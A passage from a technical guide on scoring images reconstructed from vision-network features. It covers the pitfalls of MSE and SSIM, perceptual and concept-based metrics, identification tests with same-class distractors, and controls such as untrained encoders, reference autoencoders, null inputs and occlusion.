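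Shrinking large photographs before scoring them has a large effect on their SSIM. The procedure originally recommended for SSIM shrinks any image whose shorter side exceeds 256 pixels, because people hardly notice errors in very small pixels. Lomont tested programs that skip this step on 982 images, most of them around 768 by 512 pixels. The programs' scores differed from the official ones by about 0.08 on average and by about 0.3 at worst. Part of any difference in SSIM between encoders at 224 and 512 pixels could therefore come from the choice of whether to shrink the images.

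The software also needs the range of pixel values, because the constants depend on it. According to scikit-image, its function assumes a range of 2 for decimal pixel values if the user doesn't specify one, although such values usually run from 0 to 1. This makes the constants four times too large and raises the grey patch's score inside the head from 0.04 to 0.13. Specifying 255 for pixels that run from 0 to 1 is a worse mistake, because the constants then far outweigh the other terms and even the black frame scores 0.97 inside the head. As Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)* explains, the TorchMetrics library takes the range from the data if the user gives none, so the constants can vary with the images being compared.

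The window can differ too. *Image Thresholding* (2026) gives scikit-image's default width as 7 pixels. scikit-image's instructions for matching the 2004 version are to turn on Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1.5, turn off the sample correction for covariance, and specify the range of pixel values.

### What critics of SSIM found

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller found several problems with SSIM besides its sensitivity near black. For example, SSIM is often close to 1 along strong edges, even when the noise is equally strong across the whole image. The outline of a cut-out part is a strong edge, which is another reason to score the part's interior separately.

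They also advise against using SSIM on colour images. The original method works on a grey version of each image, and different colours can have the same grey value. Lomont shows recoloured versions of a portrait that score 1.000 against the original. Some programs avoid this by scoring each colour channel separately, but their methods differ. If the concept under test is a colour, MSE on the red, green and blue values is better than SSIM on grey images.

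A more basic criticism is that SSIM may add little to MSE. Within a window of equally weighted pixels,

MSE = *σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ² − 2*σ*ₓᵧ + (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)²,

so both scores combine the same means, variances and covariance. In the hand-computed window this gives 1,600 + 400 − 1,600 + 100 = 500, as before. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller cite work by Dosselmann and Yang, who compared SSIM without its constants to MSE computed in the same windows. Across a range of images, the relationship between the two had an *R*² of 0.93 to 1.0.

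Images with the same MSE can have very different SSIM scores. Wang and colleagues started from a noisy image and searched for others with the same MSE of 2,500 but the highest or lowest possible SSIM. They reached 0.93 and −0.54. Ordinary reconstructions with the same MSE probably differ much less in SSIM, because they don't come from a deliberate search for extremes. A good MSE and a good SSIM for the same reconstruction therefore shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

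The evidence that SSIM matches human judgement is also narrow. SSIM matched people's ratings of 344 compressed photographs better than PSNR did. But when Venkataramanan and colleagues tested 13 versions of SSIM, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.79 to 0.95 on one image collection and only 0.61 to 0.76 on another with 24 kinds of damage. The people in these studies rated picture quality, not whether a cat's head was still recognisable. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out that SSIM doesn't account for whether the damage affects an important object or the background.

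### Why researchers still use them

Unlike learned perceptual scores, MSE and SSIM don't need an additional network, whose training can influence the result. Both take little compute, and anyone with the images and the settings can recompute them and trace a bad score to particular pixels or windows. SSIM is useful alongside MSE because it can detect a loss of contrast even when the error is low.

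Pixel scores are most informative when they are good. If a decoder clearly beats the average-part baseline inside the mask, on photographs it was not trained on, the features must have supplied some detail about this particular head. If it doesn't, the features may not encode the head, or they may encode it but the reconstruction places it a few pixels off.

### Checklist for a reported MSE or SSIM

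- **Scale:** Find the pixel range, and convert MSE to the same scale before comparing studies.
- **Region:** Check whether the score covers the whole frame or only the part. For a whole-frame score, find out how much of the frame is blank and what colour the blank area is.
- **Baselines:** Look for the scores of a blank frame and an average part, and work out the share of the baseline error removed.
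- **Test images:** Confirm that the decoder had not trained on them, especially if the training loss was also MSE.
- **SSIM settings:** Look for the software, window, pixel range, any shrinking of the image and the treatment of edges. Without them, small differences between papers mean little.
- **Colour:** Check whether the program converted the images to grey. If it did, SSIM says nothing about hue.
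- **Averaging:** See whether the authors averaged MSE or PSNR over the images, and how much the scores vary.
- **Type of error:** Look at the reconstructions next to their targets, to see whether a poor score comes from blur, a small shift, a change in brightness or a missing part.

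## Scoring content: perceptual distance, identification and detecting the concept again

Suppose one decoder draws a cat's head perfectly but too far to the left, and another leaves the frame blank. Only the first image shows the concept, but its head doesn't line up with the target's, while most of the blank image's pixels match the target's empty background. In *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues (2026) made nearly this comparison with photographs of clothing, scoring each one against a shifted copy of itself and against a plain white image.

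| Compared with the original | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | CSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted copy | 0.663 | 0.448 | 0.953 |
| Plain white image | 0.731 | 0.457 | 0.069 |

The white image has a better SSIM than the shifted garment. LPIPS, which compares the features a network computes from two images, gives them nearly the same score. Only CSIM, which compares lists of concepts, gives the white image a clearly worse score. Besides measuring distance to the target, researchers can check whether a reconstruction can be matched to its original among other images, or whether the concept can be detected in it again.

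### Distances in another network's features

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). A program runs both images through a judging network, such as AlexNet or VGG, and takes the features from several layers. At each position in a layer's grid it scales the list of features to length 1. It then subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight, and adds up the squares. The distance is the average over positions, summed over the layers:

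*d* = Σₗ (1/*P*ₗ) · Σₚ ‖*w*ₗ ⊙ (*a*ₗₚ − *b*ₗₚ)‖².

Here *P*ₗ is the number of positions in layer *l*, *a*ₗₚ and *b*ₗₚ are the scaled lists at position *p*, *w*ₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. For example, if a layer's two features are (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the reconstruction, scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1, the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A reconstruction with (6, 8) would have a distance of 0, because scaling keeps only the proportions between the features.

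To learn the weights and test the result, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64 × 64 pixel image patch and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. Squared error agreed with people's choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Features from three trained classifiers, before any weighting, agreed 67.0% to 68.9% of the time. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, but a metric can score higher than this. If four people in five prefer one version, a metric that picks it scores 80%, while a person who has an 80% chance of picking it scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average.

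The feature distances were also more sensitive to blur than SSIM, which makes them useful for judging decoders trained on squared error. But LPIPS compares features at matching positions, so a large shift raises it. A blank background dilutes both LPIPS and the pixel scores, so it helps to crop both images to the annotated part.

CLIP similarity summarises each image as one list of numbers, called an embedding, so it doesn't compare images position by position. The score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) similarly joins the embeddings from CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINO, and uses one minus the cosine similarity as the distance. Fu, Tamir and colleagues adjusted a small share of the networks' weights so that, of two images, the one people judged more similar to a reference would have the smaller distance to it.

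Fu and colleagues' test images differ in pose, layout, colour and shape, as reconstructions often do. For each set, an image generator made three pictures from the same short prompt, and people chose which of two was more like the third. SSIM matched their choices 57.3% of the time, LPIPS 70.7%, CLIP 83.1%, DINO 90.1% and DreamSim 96.2%. These percentages are much higher than those for the small patches partly because Fu and colleagues kept only the sets on which at least six people had all made the same choice, about 20,000 of the original 100,000. DreamSim was also trained on other sets from the same collection.

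A metric with a high agreement rate can still be unsuitable for some concepts. Flipping the reference image left to right changed DreamSim's choices less than removing colour, shading or structure did, so DreamSim is a poor test of which way a cat faces. In searches for similar pictures, OpenCLIP mostly returned pictures of the same kind of object but could miss the object's size and place in the frame. CLIP similarity is therefore better for testing whether features encode "cat" than whether they encode the tilt of the cat's head.

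A single similarity score does not show in which respect two images are alike. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) collected about a million human judgements on named aspects such as colour, pose or lighting, and used them to train TPIPS, which takes two images and a phrase and returns their similarity in that respect. TPIPS agreed with people more closely than the strongest general vision-language models, which often disagreed with human judgements. A researcher could prompt it with "direction the head is facing". It did well on images from 17 editing, compositing and 3D programs that it had not trained on, but these did not include reconstructions from features, so researchers would still need to check it against a small set of human judgements. *CLPIPS* (2026), which retrains LPIPS on people's rankings, also concludes that existing metrics do not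 adequately capture judgements specific to a task or a person.

### Choosing a judge unrelated to the encoder

The network under test should not also score the reconstruction, because it can recognise images that people cannot. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for images with nearly the same features as a photograph at a chosen layer of each of ten vision networks. The networks recognised the images from late layers as well as the photographs. People choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance (about 6%), and many of the images looked like noise to them.

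Scoring such an image with the encoder's own late features would give an almost perfect result, which would confirm that the search had worked but not that the image showed the concept. Feather and colleagues also found that recognition by other networks predicted human recognition well. It is therefore safer to score with a network that has a different design and different training, because a similar network may share the encoder's errors.

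The same circularity can affect identification tests. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe an example from their own group's reanalysis of a brain-scan study, in which the images were generated from CLIP features predicted from the scans. When CLIP also measured the similarity, about 75% of pairwise comparisons were correct, although the images differed substantially from their targets. With pixel correlation, which doesn't use CLIP, accuracy was close to chance.

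LPIPS with AlexNet features is a poor metric for reconstructions from AlexNet, and DreamSim is a poor one for reconstructions from CLIP or DINO because it contains both. If a decoder was trained with a perceptual loss, as Zheng and colleagues' was, a similar distance partly measures how well the training went. It helps to use two unrelated metrics, because if they rank the encoders' reconstructions differently, the ranking probably depends on the metric.

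### Identification tests

Pairwise identification, the score that stayed above chance in the brain-scan case study, tests whether the reconstruction is closer to the original than to just one other image, called a distractor. In a one-in-*N* test, the reconstruction has to be closer to the original than to any of *N* − 1 distractors, and chance is 1/*N*.

A good pairwise score doesn't guarantee a good one-in-*N* score. If each reconstruction is tested against the same 99 distractors one at a time, the pairwise score is the average share of distractors that are farther from the reconstruction than the original is. A score of 95% means that, on average, about five distractors are closer than the original. The corresponding one-in-100 score could be anything from 0%, if the original never comes first, to 95%, if it comes first for 95% of the photographs and last for the rest.

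Kamitani and Shirakawa use a one-in-100 identification test to separate genuine reconstructions, which carry information from the target, from spurious ones, which get their content from a prior or a category. Both kinds tend to look realistic, so in their illustration realism multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06. They suppose that a genuine reconstruction passes the identification test with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.01, so passing multiplies the odds by 90. If a reconstruction was initially thought 10% likely to be genuine, realism would raise that probability to 10.5%, and successful identification would raise it to 91%.

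They use "phantom evidence" to mean the evidence that a viewer wrongly sees in a convincing picture. The viewer treats the picture as a match from among *N* possible images, but the generator can effectively produce only *k*, a much smaller number, so the viewer overestimates the evidence by a factor of *N*/*k*. In their example, *N* is a million and *k* is 50, so the factor is 20,000. Higher resolution increases *N* but not *k*, so it makes the picture more impressive without making it better evidence.

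A single pairwise success is weak evidence. A spurious reconstruction has an even chance of passing, so a success can at most double the odds that the reconstruction is not spurious. Repeating the test with more distractors helps less than it seems, because the results are correlated. A reconstruction that shows only "some cat" will pass against every dog, cow or horse distractor for the same reason.

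### Distractors from the same class

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, calculated how far class alone can raise a pairwise score. Suppose the test set has *k* equally common classes (this *k* is unrelated to the one above). The reconstruction wins with probability *q* against a distractor from another class, but only by chance against one from its own. For a large test set, the expected accuracy is

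accuracy = 0.5/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) · *q*.

With two classes and *q* = 1, the accuracy is 75%, even though the reconstructions contain nothing that distinguishes one member of a class from another. More classes would inflate the accuracy further, to 90% with Wang and Zhu's five mammals and 95% with ten classes.

One-in-*N* tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. If 100 candidates include 20 of each mammal, a reconstruction that reveals only the class leaves 20 candidates to guess from and succeeds 5% of the time. If a genuine reconstruction succeeds 90% of the time, a success favours it by 18 to 1, compared with 90 to 1 against guessing among all 100. If all 100 candidates are cats, knowing the class doesn't help and the ratio is 90 to 1 again.

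Cats can also differ in ways unrelated to the concept, such as the brightness of the photograph or the colour of the sofa. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend controlling such cues, drawing distractors from the same category, and testing on kinds of image absent from the training data. For a claim about heads, the candidates could be cropped heads of similar size and brightness. For a claim about one attribute, an even better distractor is an edited copy of the original, like those in Klotz and colleagues' bird pairs. If reconstructions are reliably closer to the version the encoder received, the features must contain some information about what the edit changed.

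Very hard distractors can also make good reconstructions fail. If using near-identical cats as distractors reduced the success rate of genuine reconstructions from 0.9 to 0.3 while chance stayed at 0.01, the ratio of success to chance would drop from 90 to 30. A failure against such distractors may only mean that the decoder's images are too blurry to show the difference.

The similarity score used for the comparison also needs checking, because squared error tends to match a blurred grey reconstruction to whichever candidate has the least contrast. The researcher can detect this by counting how often each candidate is the closest match. If one smooth grey cat image is the closest match for a third of the photographs, the researcher should equalise the candidates' contrast or use correlation, which ignores differences in overall contrast.

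People can do the matching instead of a program. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) describes a test in which people matched an image reconstructed from a network's features to one of two options. It also used LPIPS in place of people. On small images from CIFAR10, people and LPIPS ranked five networks in the same order, but their success rates differed. For one VGG16, people matched 39% of the images correctly and LPIPS matched 4%. For an InceptionV3, the figures were 82% and 54%. LPIPS may therefore be good enough for ranking encoders, but its success rate is not an estimate of people's.

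### Detecting the concept again

For a claim such as "the features encode that there is a head", the reconstruction doesn't have to resemble the original in other respects. Without seeing the original, people or a classifier can judge whether the reconstruction contains a head. The researcher then compares their answers with the original's annotations.

The test set needs photographs without the concept. If 90 out of 100 photographs contain a head, a decoder that always draws one agrees with the annotations 90% of the time. The researcher should report how often the reconstruction shows a head when the photograph contains one and, separately, how often it shows one when the photograph doesn't. Both rates are 100% for this decoder, so a head in its reconstruction is no evidence that the photograph contains one.

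If the claim includes where the head is, a segmentation program can outline the head in the reconstruction. Network Dissection's overlap score then compares this outline with the annotator's by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. A small shift lowers the score less for a large part than for a small one. A square head 60 pixels wide that moves sideways by 6 pixels scores 54/66 = 0.82, while a leg 10 pixels wide that moves the same distance scores 4/16 = 0.25.

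The program also makes mistakes on ordinary photographs, so its score on the originals is the upper limit to expect for the reconstructions. An average outline from the training set provides a baseline, showing how much of the score comes from heads tending to be in similar places. A program trained on sharp photographs may also miss a blurred head that people can still recognise. Having people label a sample of the reconstructions would reveal this.

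Segmentation can also show which kinds of object are missing from a whole scene. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran a segmentation network with 336 object classes on 10,000 real photographs and 10,000 generated images, and compared the area that each class covered. They also compared two random samples of real photographs to see how much difference chance alone produces. A generator of church scenes produced too few people, cars and fences.

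They then found the image closest to a particular photograph that the generator's later layers could produce, and segmented both. Large human figures were missing entirely, and the scene was filled in so that a viewer who saw only the reconstruction would have had no reason to suspect an omission. Comparing each photograph with its own reconstruction matters because the total area covered by beds across all images would stay the same if a decoder moved beds from one bedroom to another.

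Bau and colleagues were testing generators, and their search had access to the original photograph, so the absence of people from the reconstructions was a limitation of the generator. Before concluding that an encoder discards people, a researcher should check that the generator can generate them.

### Comparing lists of concepts

CSIM, the measure that separated the shifted garment from the white image, compares many concepts at once. Roberts and colleagues took features from DINOv3 and trained a sparse autoencoder to express them as combinations of 1,000 concepts, which it found in photographs of clothing without labels. Each image becomes a list *u* of how strongly each concept is present, and the score is the cosine similarity between two lists:

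CSIM = (*u*₁ · *u*₂) / (‖*u*₁‖ ‖*u*₂‖).

The lists show which concepts contributed to a low score, and users can change each concept's weight. In a smaller version with 100 concepts, pairs of long-sleeved and short-sleeved garments had an average similarity of about 0.5. Keeping only the sleeve concepts reduced it to 0.09, and removing them instead raised it to 0.59. Some of this difference was inevitable, because Roberts and colleagues had chosen the garments by how strongly those same concepts responded.

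To test encoding, a researcher could keep only the concepts that correspond to the annotation. They would first have to check the match, because the program found the concepts by itself and people named them afterwards. CSIM also misses some large changes. It was still 0.997 after removing all colour, 0.956 after inverting the image and 0.995 after flipping it left to right. It is therefore unsuitable for claims about colour or direction. Because it relies on DINOv3, it may also be unreliable for evaluating that encoder and related ones. Roberts and colleagues have not yet compared it with human judgements.

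### Which score tests which claim

| Claim about the features | Suitable score | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| They encode that a head is present | Detection by people or a classifier | Detections for photographs without a head |
| They encode where the head is | Overlap between the detected and annotated outlines | An average outline, and the program's score on the originals |
| They encode the kind of animal | Agreement between a classifier's answer and the label, or CLIP similarity | Chance, or the similarity between different animals |
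| They encode which way the head faces | People's answers, or identification against heads facing other ways | Chance; avoid DreamSim and CSIM |
| They encode the colour of the fur | Squared error on colour values inside the mask, or TPIPS prompted with "fur colour" | The average colour for that kind of animal |
| They encode the texture of the fur | LPIPS on the cropped part, with an unrelated judging network | A smooth patch of the right colour |
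| They encode one attribute, such as a spotted breast | Pairwise identification against an edited copy | 50% |
| They encode this particular head | One-in-*N* identification among heads of the same class | 1/*N* |
| They encode the head's exact appearance | Squared error and SSIM inside the mask | An average head in the same outline |
| They lose some kinds of object in a scene | Area of each object class in each original and its reconstruction | Whether the decoder can draw those objects |

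## Controls that separate the features from the decoder

The scores in the last section depend on what the features contain, how well the decoder can use it, and what information about images the decoder already has (its prior). A score may be high largely because of the prior, or low only because the decoder is too weak. To tell these cases apart, researchers change one part of the test at a time and compare the scores.

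### An untrained encoder

The researcher randomizes the weights of a copy of the encoder, trains a new decoder on the copy's features, and scores the results the same way. This separates the effect of the encoder's training from the effect of its design.

Untrained networks often give better reconstructions than trained ones. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) ran search without a regulariser on VGG-19 with trained weights and with random weights. With random weights, they recovered photographically accurate images from every convolutional layer and rough contours from the first two fully connected layers. With trained weights, they could rarely recover even the contours from the last of the five pooling layers. At one deep layer, 100 steps on the random network gave a better image than 2,000 steps on the trained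 one, and another 2,000 steps on the trained network didn't help.

For each layer of the main random network, He and colleagues drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a photograph of a monkey, so the weights were not entirely random. They also tried random weights without this selection on one photograph, and these too gave a lower error than the trained weights.

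Search can also miss information that the features contain, as it did with the colours in AlexNet. A follow-up paper, *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2017), used trained decoders instead. On photographs the decoders had not seen, the reconstruction error rose steeply with depth for trained VGG16 but slowly for random VGG16. At the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, the difference in error between the trained and random versions was very small.

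Random weights preserve images well because they haven't been trained to favour some details over others. Schneider and Vlachos, who developed ClaDec, cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a random projection into fewer dimensions roughly preserves the distances between points if enough dimensions remain. Two photographs that differ only in the colour of a sofa will therefore still have different features, and a decoder can learn to tell them apart. Training a network to recognise cats can lead it to discard the sofa's colour. He et al. suggest that training both discards details that don't matter for the class and stores the rest in a form that is harder to decode. Their experiments don't separate the two effects, but their decoders learned faster from random features, which suggests that the form matters.

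Schneider and Vlachos measured how reconstruction error changed as a classifier trained on a task with ten classes. The error was 5.4 before training, 6.6 after four passes through the training images and 6.1 after 64. However, some objects in the untrained network's reconstructions visibly had the wrong shape, so its lower pixel error did not always mean a better likeness.

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of each layer's input a decoder could recover from that layer's output in 13 trained convolutional networks. They then replaced that layer's weights with random ones and measured again. The trained weights preserved less in 10 of the 13 networks, but most of the differences were small. The average change in *R*² ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on small images.

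An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. In ResNet50 the average was −0.003, but copying only the trained filters' directions (the patterns they respond to) onto random weights raised *R*² by 0.035, while copying only how often the trained units were active lowered it by 0.022.

These small differences are compatible with the large ones in VGG. Spiridonov and colleagues fed the trained and random versions of a layer the same input, so losses could not build up from one layer to the next, as they can when the whole image is reconstructed from a deep layer.

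There is less evidence on current transformers. *UniSpace* (2026) took a pretrained vision transformer and replaced only the first step, which turns each image patch into a list of features, with a random version. Reconstructions from the features right after this step were almost equally accurate, at 39.29 decibels with the trained version and 39.68 with the random one. After the last block, accuracy was 20.96 decibels with the trained version and 24.66 with the random one, which had less than half the squared error. The later blocks, which kept their training, can therefore carry fine detail to the end of the network. According to *UniSpace*, they suppress it only when the input has the form they learned to process.

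Most of this encoder's weights are trained, whereas *LongCat-Next* (2026) compares a pretrained vision transformer with a random one. It suggests two reasons why a decoder can work with the random one. First, each block adds its result to its input, so some original pixel information can pass straight through. Second, the random transformer's output resembles noise, which a decoder may be able to remove more easily.

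A decoder may recover information that is of little use to the rest of a network. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) trained a model on tasks about the category, identity and position of objects, using features from a frozen vision encoder. With a random encoder, the model barely learned the tasks, reaching an accuracy of 0.596, compared with 0.771 with a pretrained one.

Comparing errors by region as well as in total helps test a claim about heads. Suppose the untrained encoder gives a squared error of 100 both inside and outside the head, and the trained encoder gives 120 inside and 300 outside. Training increased the error in both regions, but much less inside the head. That would be evidence that the encoder learned to preserve information about heads, which the total error alone would not show.

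The comparison with a randomly weighted network is fair only if both decoders have the same design, training images and training time. One set of random weights may be unusually good or bad, so the researcher should try several. The scale of the weights also matters. In tests by He and colleagues, most random distributions gave results with no visible difference, but a standard deviation of 1, far larger than their usual 0.015, gave visibly different ones. Some networks rescale their features using averages stored during training, and the researcher has to recompute these for the random weights.

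### A reference autoencoder

If a reconstruction lacks the whiskers in the original image, the encoder may have lost them or the decoder may be unable to draw them. To separate these causes, Schneider and Vlachos compare their method, ClaDec, with a reference autoencoder. ClaDec uses a fixed classifier as the encoder and trains only the decoder. The reference autoencoder has the same architecture, but its encoder and decoder are trained together. If the reference draws the whiskers and ClaDec doesn't, they are missing because of the classifier's features. If neither draws them, the test can't show whether the classifier encodes whiskers.

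The reference usually has the lower error, but this doesn't mean that it preserves every concept better. Schneider and Vlachos explain this with an encoder that computes a single number from two unrelated numbers. Suppose these are the brightness of a picture, with a variance of 9, and the position of an ear, with a variance of 1. The reference keeps the brightness, because that leaves an error of only 1. A classifier whose task depends on the ear keeps the ear's position instead. Its decoder reproduces that position exactly but can do no better than output the average brightness, so the error is 9.

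To test whether something similar happens in real networks, they trained new classifiers on the reconstructions alone. If the original classifier's features preserve what matters for the class, a new classifier should learn more from ClaDec's reconstructions than from the reference's. The table shows their results for VGG on CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small images in 100 classes.

| Layer, counted from the end | Error, ClaDec | Error, reference | Accuracy, ClaDec | Accuracy, reference |
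|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 1 (last) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

At the fourth layer from the end, ClaDec has five times the error of the reference, but its pictures are better for learning the classes. The same holds at every other layer except the last.

The last layer consists of 100 numbers, one for each class. The original classifier uses these numbers to identify the right class for more than 45% of the test pictures. A new classifier, trained on pictures the decoder made from the same numbers, is right for only 31%. The decoder therefore lost much of the class information in the features when it turned them into pictures.

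The advantage of ClaDec's pictures was smaller in some other tests. It was at most 0.012 with VGG on a collection of clothing pictures, and it disappeared at the earliest ResNet layer tested on CIFAR-100. The untrained encoder's reconstructions had the lowest error of any stage of training, but new classifiers trained on them reached 85.0% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for those trained on the fully trained encoder's reconstructions.

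The reference has the same weakness as the concept-trained networks of Wang and Zhu, because its encoder can adapt its features to the decoder. A gap between the two systems may therefore mean that the classifier lost the information about whiskers, or that it kept the information in a form this decoder can't use. The reference also only estimates the best achievable reconstruction. At the earliest ResNet layer, ClaDec had a slightly lower error (0.003 against 0.005), so training the reference had not produced the best solution.

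A larger decoder can help show whether the form of the features is the problem. Spiridonov and colleagues found that wider decoders kept recovering more from layers that compress their input, so any single score was a lower bound. The comparison between trained and random weights was more stable, and the direction of the difference was the same with the simplest and widest decoders in 18 of 20 cases. Larger decoders can also fit patterns that aren't there. When the team shuffled the targets so that there was nothing to learn, the widest decoders still had an average *R*² of 0.12. The team based its main results on the simplest decoder and treated differences below about 0.01 as too small to interpret.

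### Null inputs

A null input contains no information about the test photograph, so the decoder's score on it is a floor that shows how much the decoder can achieve from its prior alone.

A control that uses a blank image or all-zero features gives the network an input it rarely meets in training. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026), a study of vision encoders for robots, points out that a blank image pushes an encoder's activity away from its usual range, so the error rises partly because information is missing and partly because the input is unusual. Shuffled images keep the activity much closer to normal.

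Shirakawa and colleagues made null inputs by shuffling the values of each voxel (a small volume of the brain in a scan) separately across the test pictures. This keeps each voxel's range of values but creates combinations that no real picture would produce. When testing an encoder, using the complete features of another photograph is simpler and more realistic.

*Seeing Without Seeing*, the review of work on imagined pictures, turns this control into a number:

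Λ = average score with the right input − average score with another picture's input.

This control gives the generator inputs from a different picture while keeping the generator, the number of samples and the random seeds the same. Λ is the resulting drop in score. Dividing Λ by the amount by which the original score exceeds chance gives the share of the success that depends on the right input. The review recommends calculating Λ twice, once with inputs from any other picture and once with inputs from another picture in the same category.

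Suppose a decoder's cat heads reach 90% in pairwise identification, where chance is 50%. With features from randomly chosen photographs, the score falls to 50%, so Λ, the drop in score, is 40 points, or 100% of the margin above chance. With features from other cats, the score falls only to 82%, so Λ is 8 points, or 20% of the margin. Most of the success therefore comes from knowing that the animal is a cat. The remaining 8 points may come from the sofa, so they don't prove that the whiskers are right. The review proposes Λ as a diagnostic and notes that nobody has yet validated it on independent data.

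With squared error, a decoder given features from the wrong photograph scores worse than one that uses no features and always outputs the average image. Suppose the pixels vary between photographs with a variance of 100, and the features allow the decoder to predict 60 of it. The error is 40 with the right features, 100 with the average image, and 160 with another photograph's features, because the decoder then adds 60 units of variation unrelated to the target. The drop from 160 to 40 counts the contribution of the features twice. The average image is therefore the better baseline for squared error, while the wrong photograph is more useful for checking whether the output depends on the features at all.

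### Ceilings and bottleneck curves

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a floor and a ceiling for methods that reconstruct pictures from brain scans. For the floor, they trained and ran each method on random numbers instead of scans. For the ceiling, they used the picture's true features, as in the recovery check. They also measured how much of the scan each method needs by compressing the scan into a short list of numbers, training the method to work from that list, and repeating this with lists of different lengths.

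Brain-Diffuser normally receives about 14,000 voxels. The table's last column shows how much of its full score it kept when given only 50 numbers.

| Measure | Floor | Ceiling | Share of full score with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

These scores would be easy to misread without the floor and ceiling. A CLIP similarity of 0.50 is barely above the floor, which is the score from random numbers, and an SSIM of 0.30 is at the ceiling, the best this generator can do.

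Even the 50 numbers overlapped a great deal, with about 16 dimensions accounting for 95% of their variation, compared with 2,257 for the scans. Very short lists were enough to capture the picture's brightness and contrast, but the class of the main object required longer ones. Mayo and colleagues conclude that the generator's prior supplies many of the details in the pictures. Their results show that the method uses little of the scan, which may well contain more information.

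Reporting a short list's score as a percentage of the full raw score can also exaggerate how well the list works. For example, if the full CLIP similarity were 0.80, a short list that reached 95% of it would score 0.76. Measured from the floor of 0.48, that is a gain of 0.28 out of a possible 0.32, or 88%.

The same method works for an encoder's features. The researcher adds a layer that compresses them into 10, 100 or 1,000 numbers, trains it together with the decoder, and plots the score for each size. If the score stops rising at 20 numbers, it probably reflects a few broad properties, such as the kind of animal, its pose and its colour. If the score is still rising at 1,000, it depends on finer information. Each size requires another round of training, so the method is most worthwhile when the decoder has a strong prior, as diffusion models do.

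*BrainBits* sets its ceiling by reconstructing images from the true features. A network test already uses the true features, so it needs a different ceiling. For an ordinary decoder, the reference autoencoder can provide one. For a diffusion model that works on compressed images, the researcher can compress the original photograph, decode it and score the result, because that generator is unlikely to produce a picture much closer to the original.

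### Removing the concept from the input

A decoder can draw a cat's head without any information from the head, because a furry body and a tail on a sofa make a cat's head likely. To test for this, the researcher covers the head in the photograph, runs the encoder again and checks whether the decoder still draws a head.

Schneider and Vlachos did something similar to find out which areas matter to a classifier. They placed a grey square 12 pixels wide at 16 positions on pictures 32 pixels wide, and compared the reconstructions before and after. In the examples they show from an early layer, the grey square reappeared in the reconstruction and the rest of the picture hardly changed. In reconstructions from the last layer, covering an important area could change the whole picture.

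Measuring importance by how much the reconstruction's pixels changed within the covered area sometimes gave odd results in early layers. A plain white background could count as the most important area, because a grey square changes white pixels so much, while the darker object counted as the least important. Checking whether the reconstruction contains a head, and whether it is the right one, is therefore a better test for a head than adding up pixel changes.

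For example, suppose a detector finds a head in 95% of reconstructions from full photographs, 60% when a square covers the head, and 94% when a square of the same size covers part of the sofa. The sofa result shows that the square itself has little effect on detection, so the rest of the scene is enough to produce a head in more than half the photographs. Suppose also that the correct cat's head can be picked out of 100 cat heads from the reconstruction 70% of the time with the full photographs, but only 2% with the head covered. The presence of a head in a reconstruction would be weak evidence that the features encode the head, but the details that identify this cat must have come from the head.

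The cover should be a simple shape larger than the head, because a cover that follows the outline exactly reveals the position of the ears to the encoder. Grey squares are also rare in photographs, so the researcher should try other covers, such as a blurred patch or a background painted in by an editing program. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that removing a target and leaving everything else intact is sometimes impossible, and recommend comparing several imperfect controls when it is. For example, the head's shadow and its effect on the line of the neck may remain after the head is removed.

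If the decoder still draws the covered head, we can't tell from this test whether the decoder filled it in or the encoder had already inferred it from the body. In a transformer, every patch can receive information from the others, so even the features at the covered position may indicate a cat.

A more direct test is to replace the cat's head with a dog's and see which head the decoder draws. If it draws the dog's head, the features must have contained it, because the context favours a cat. If it draws a cat's head, the context has outweighed whatever the features contain about the dog.

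### Held-out images, classes and combinations

Keeping the decoder's training photographs out of the test also means excluding near copies, such as two pictures of the same cat taken a second apart. Splitting the collection by animal is therefore safer than splitting it by photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues used DreamSim to identify the training pictures most similar to each test picture, a quick way to find such overlaps in any collection.

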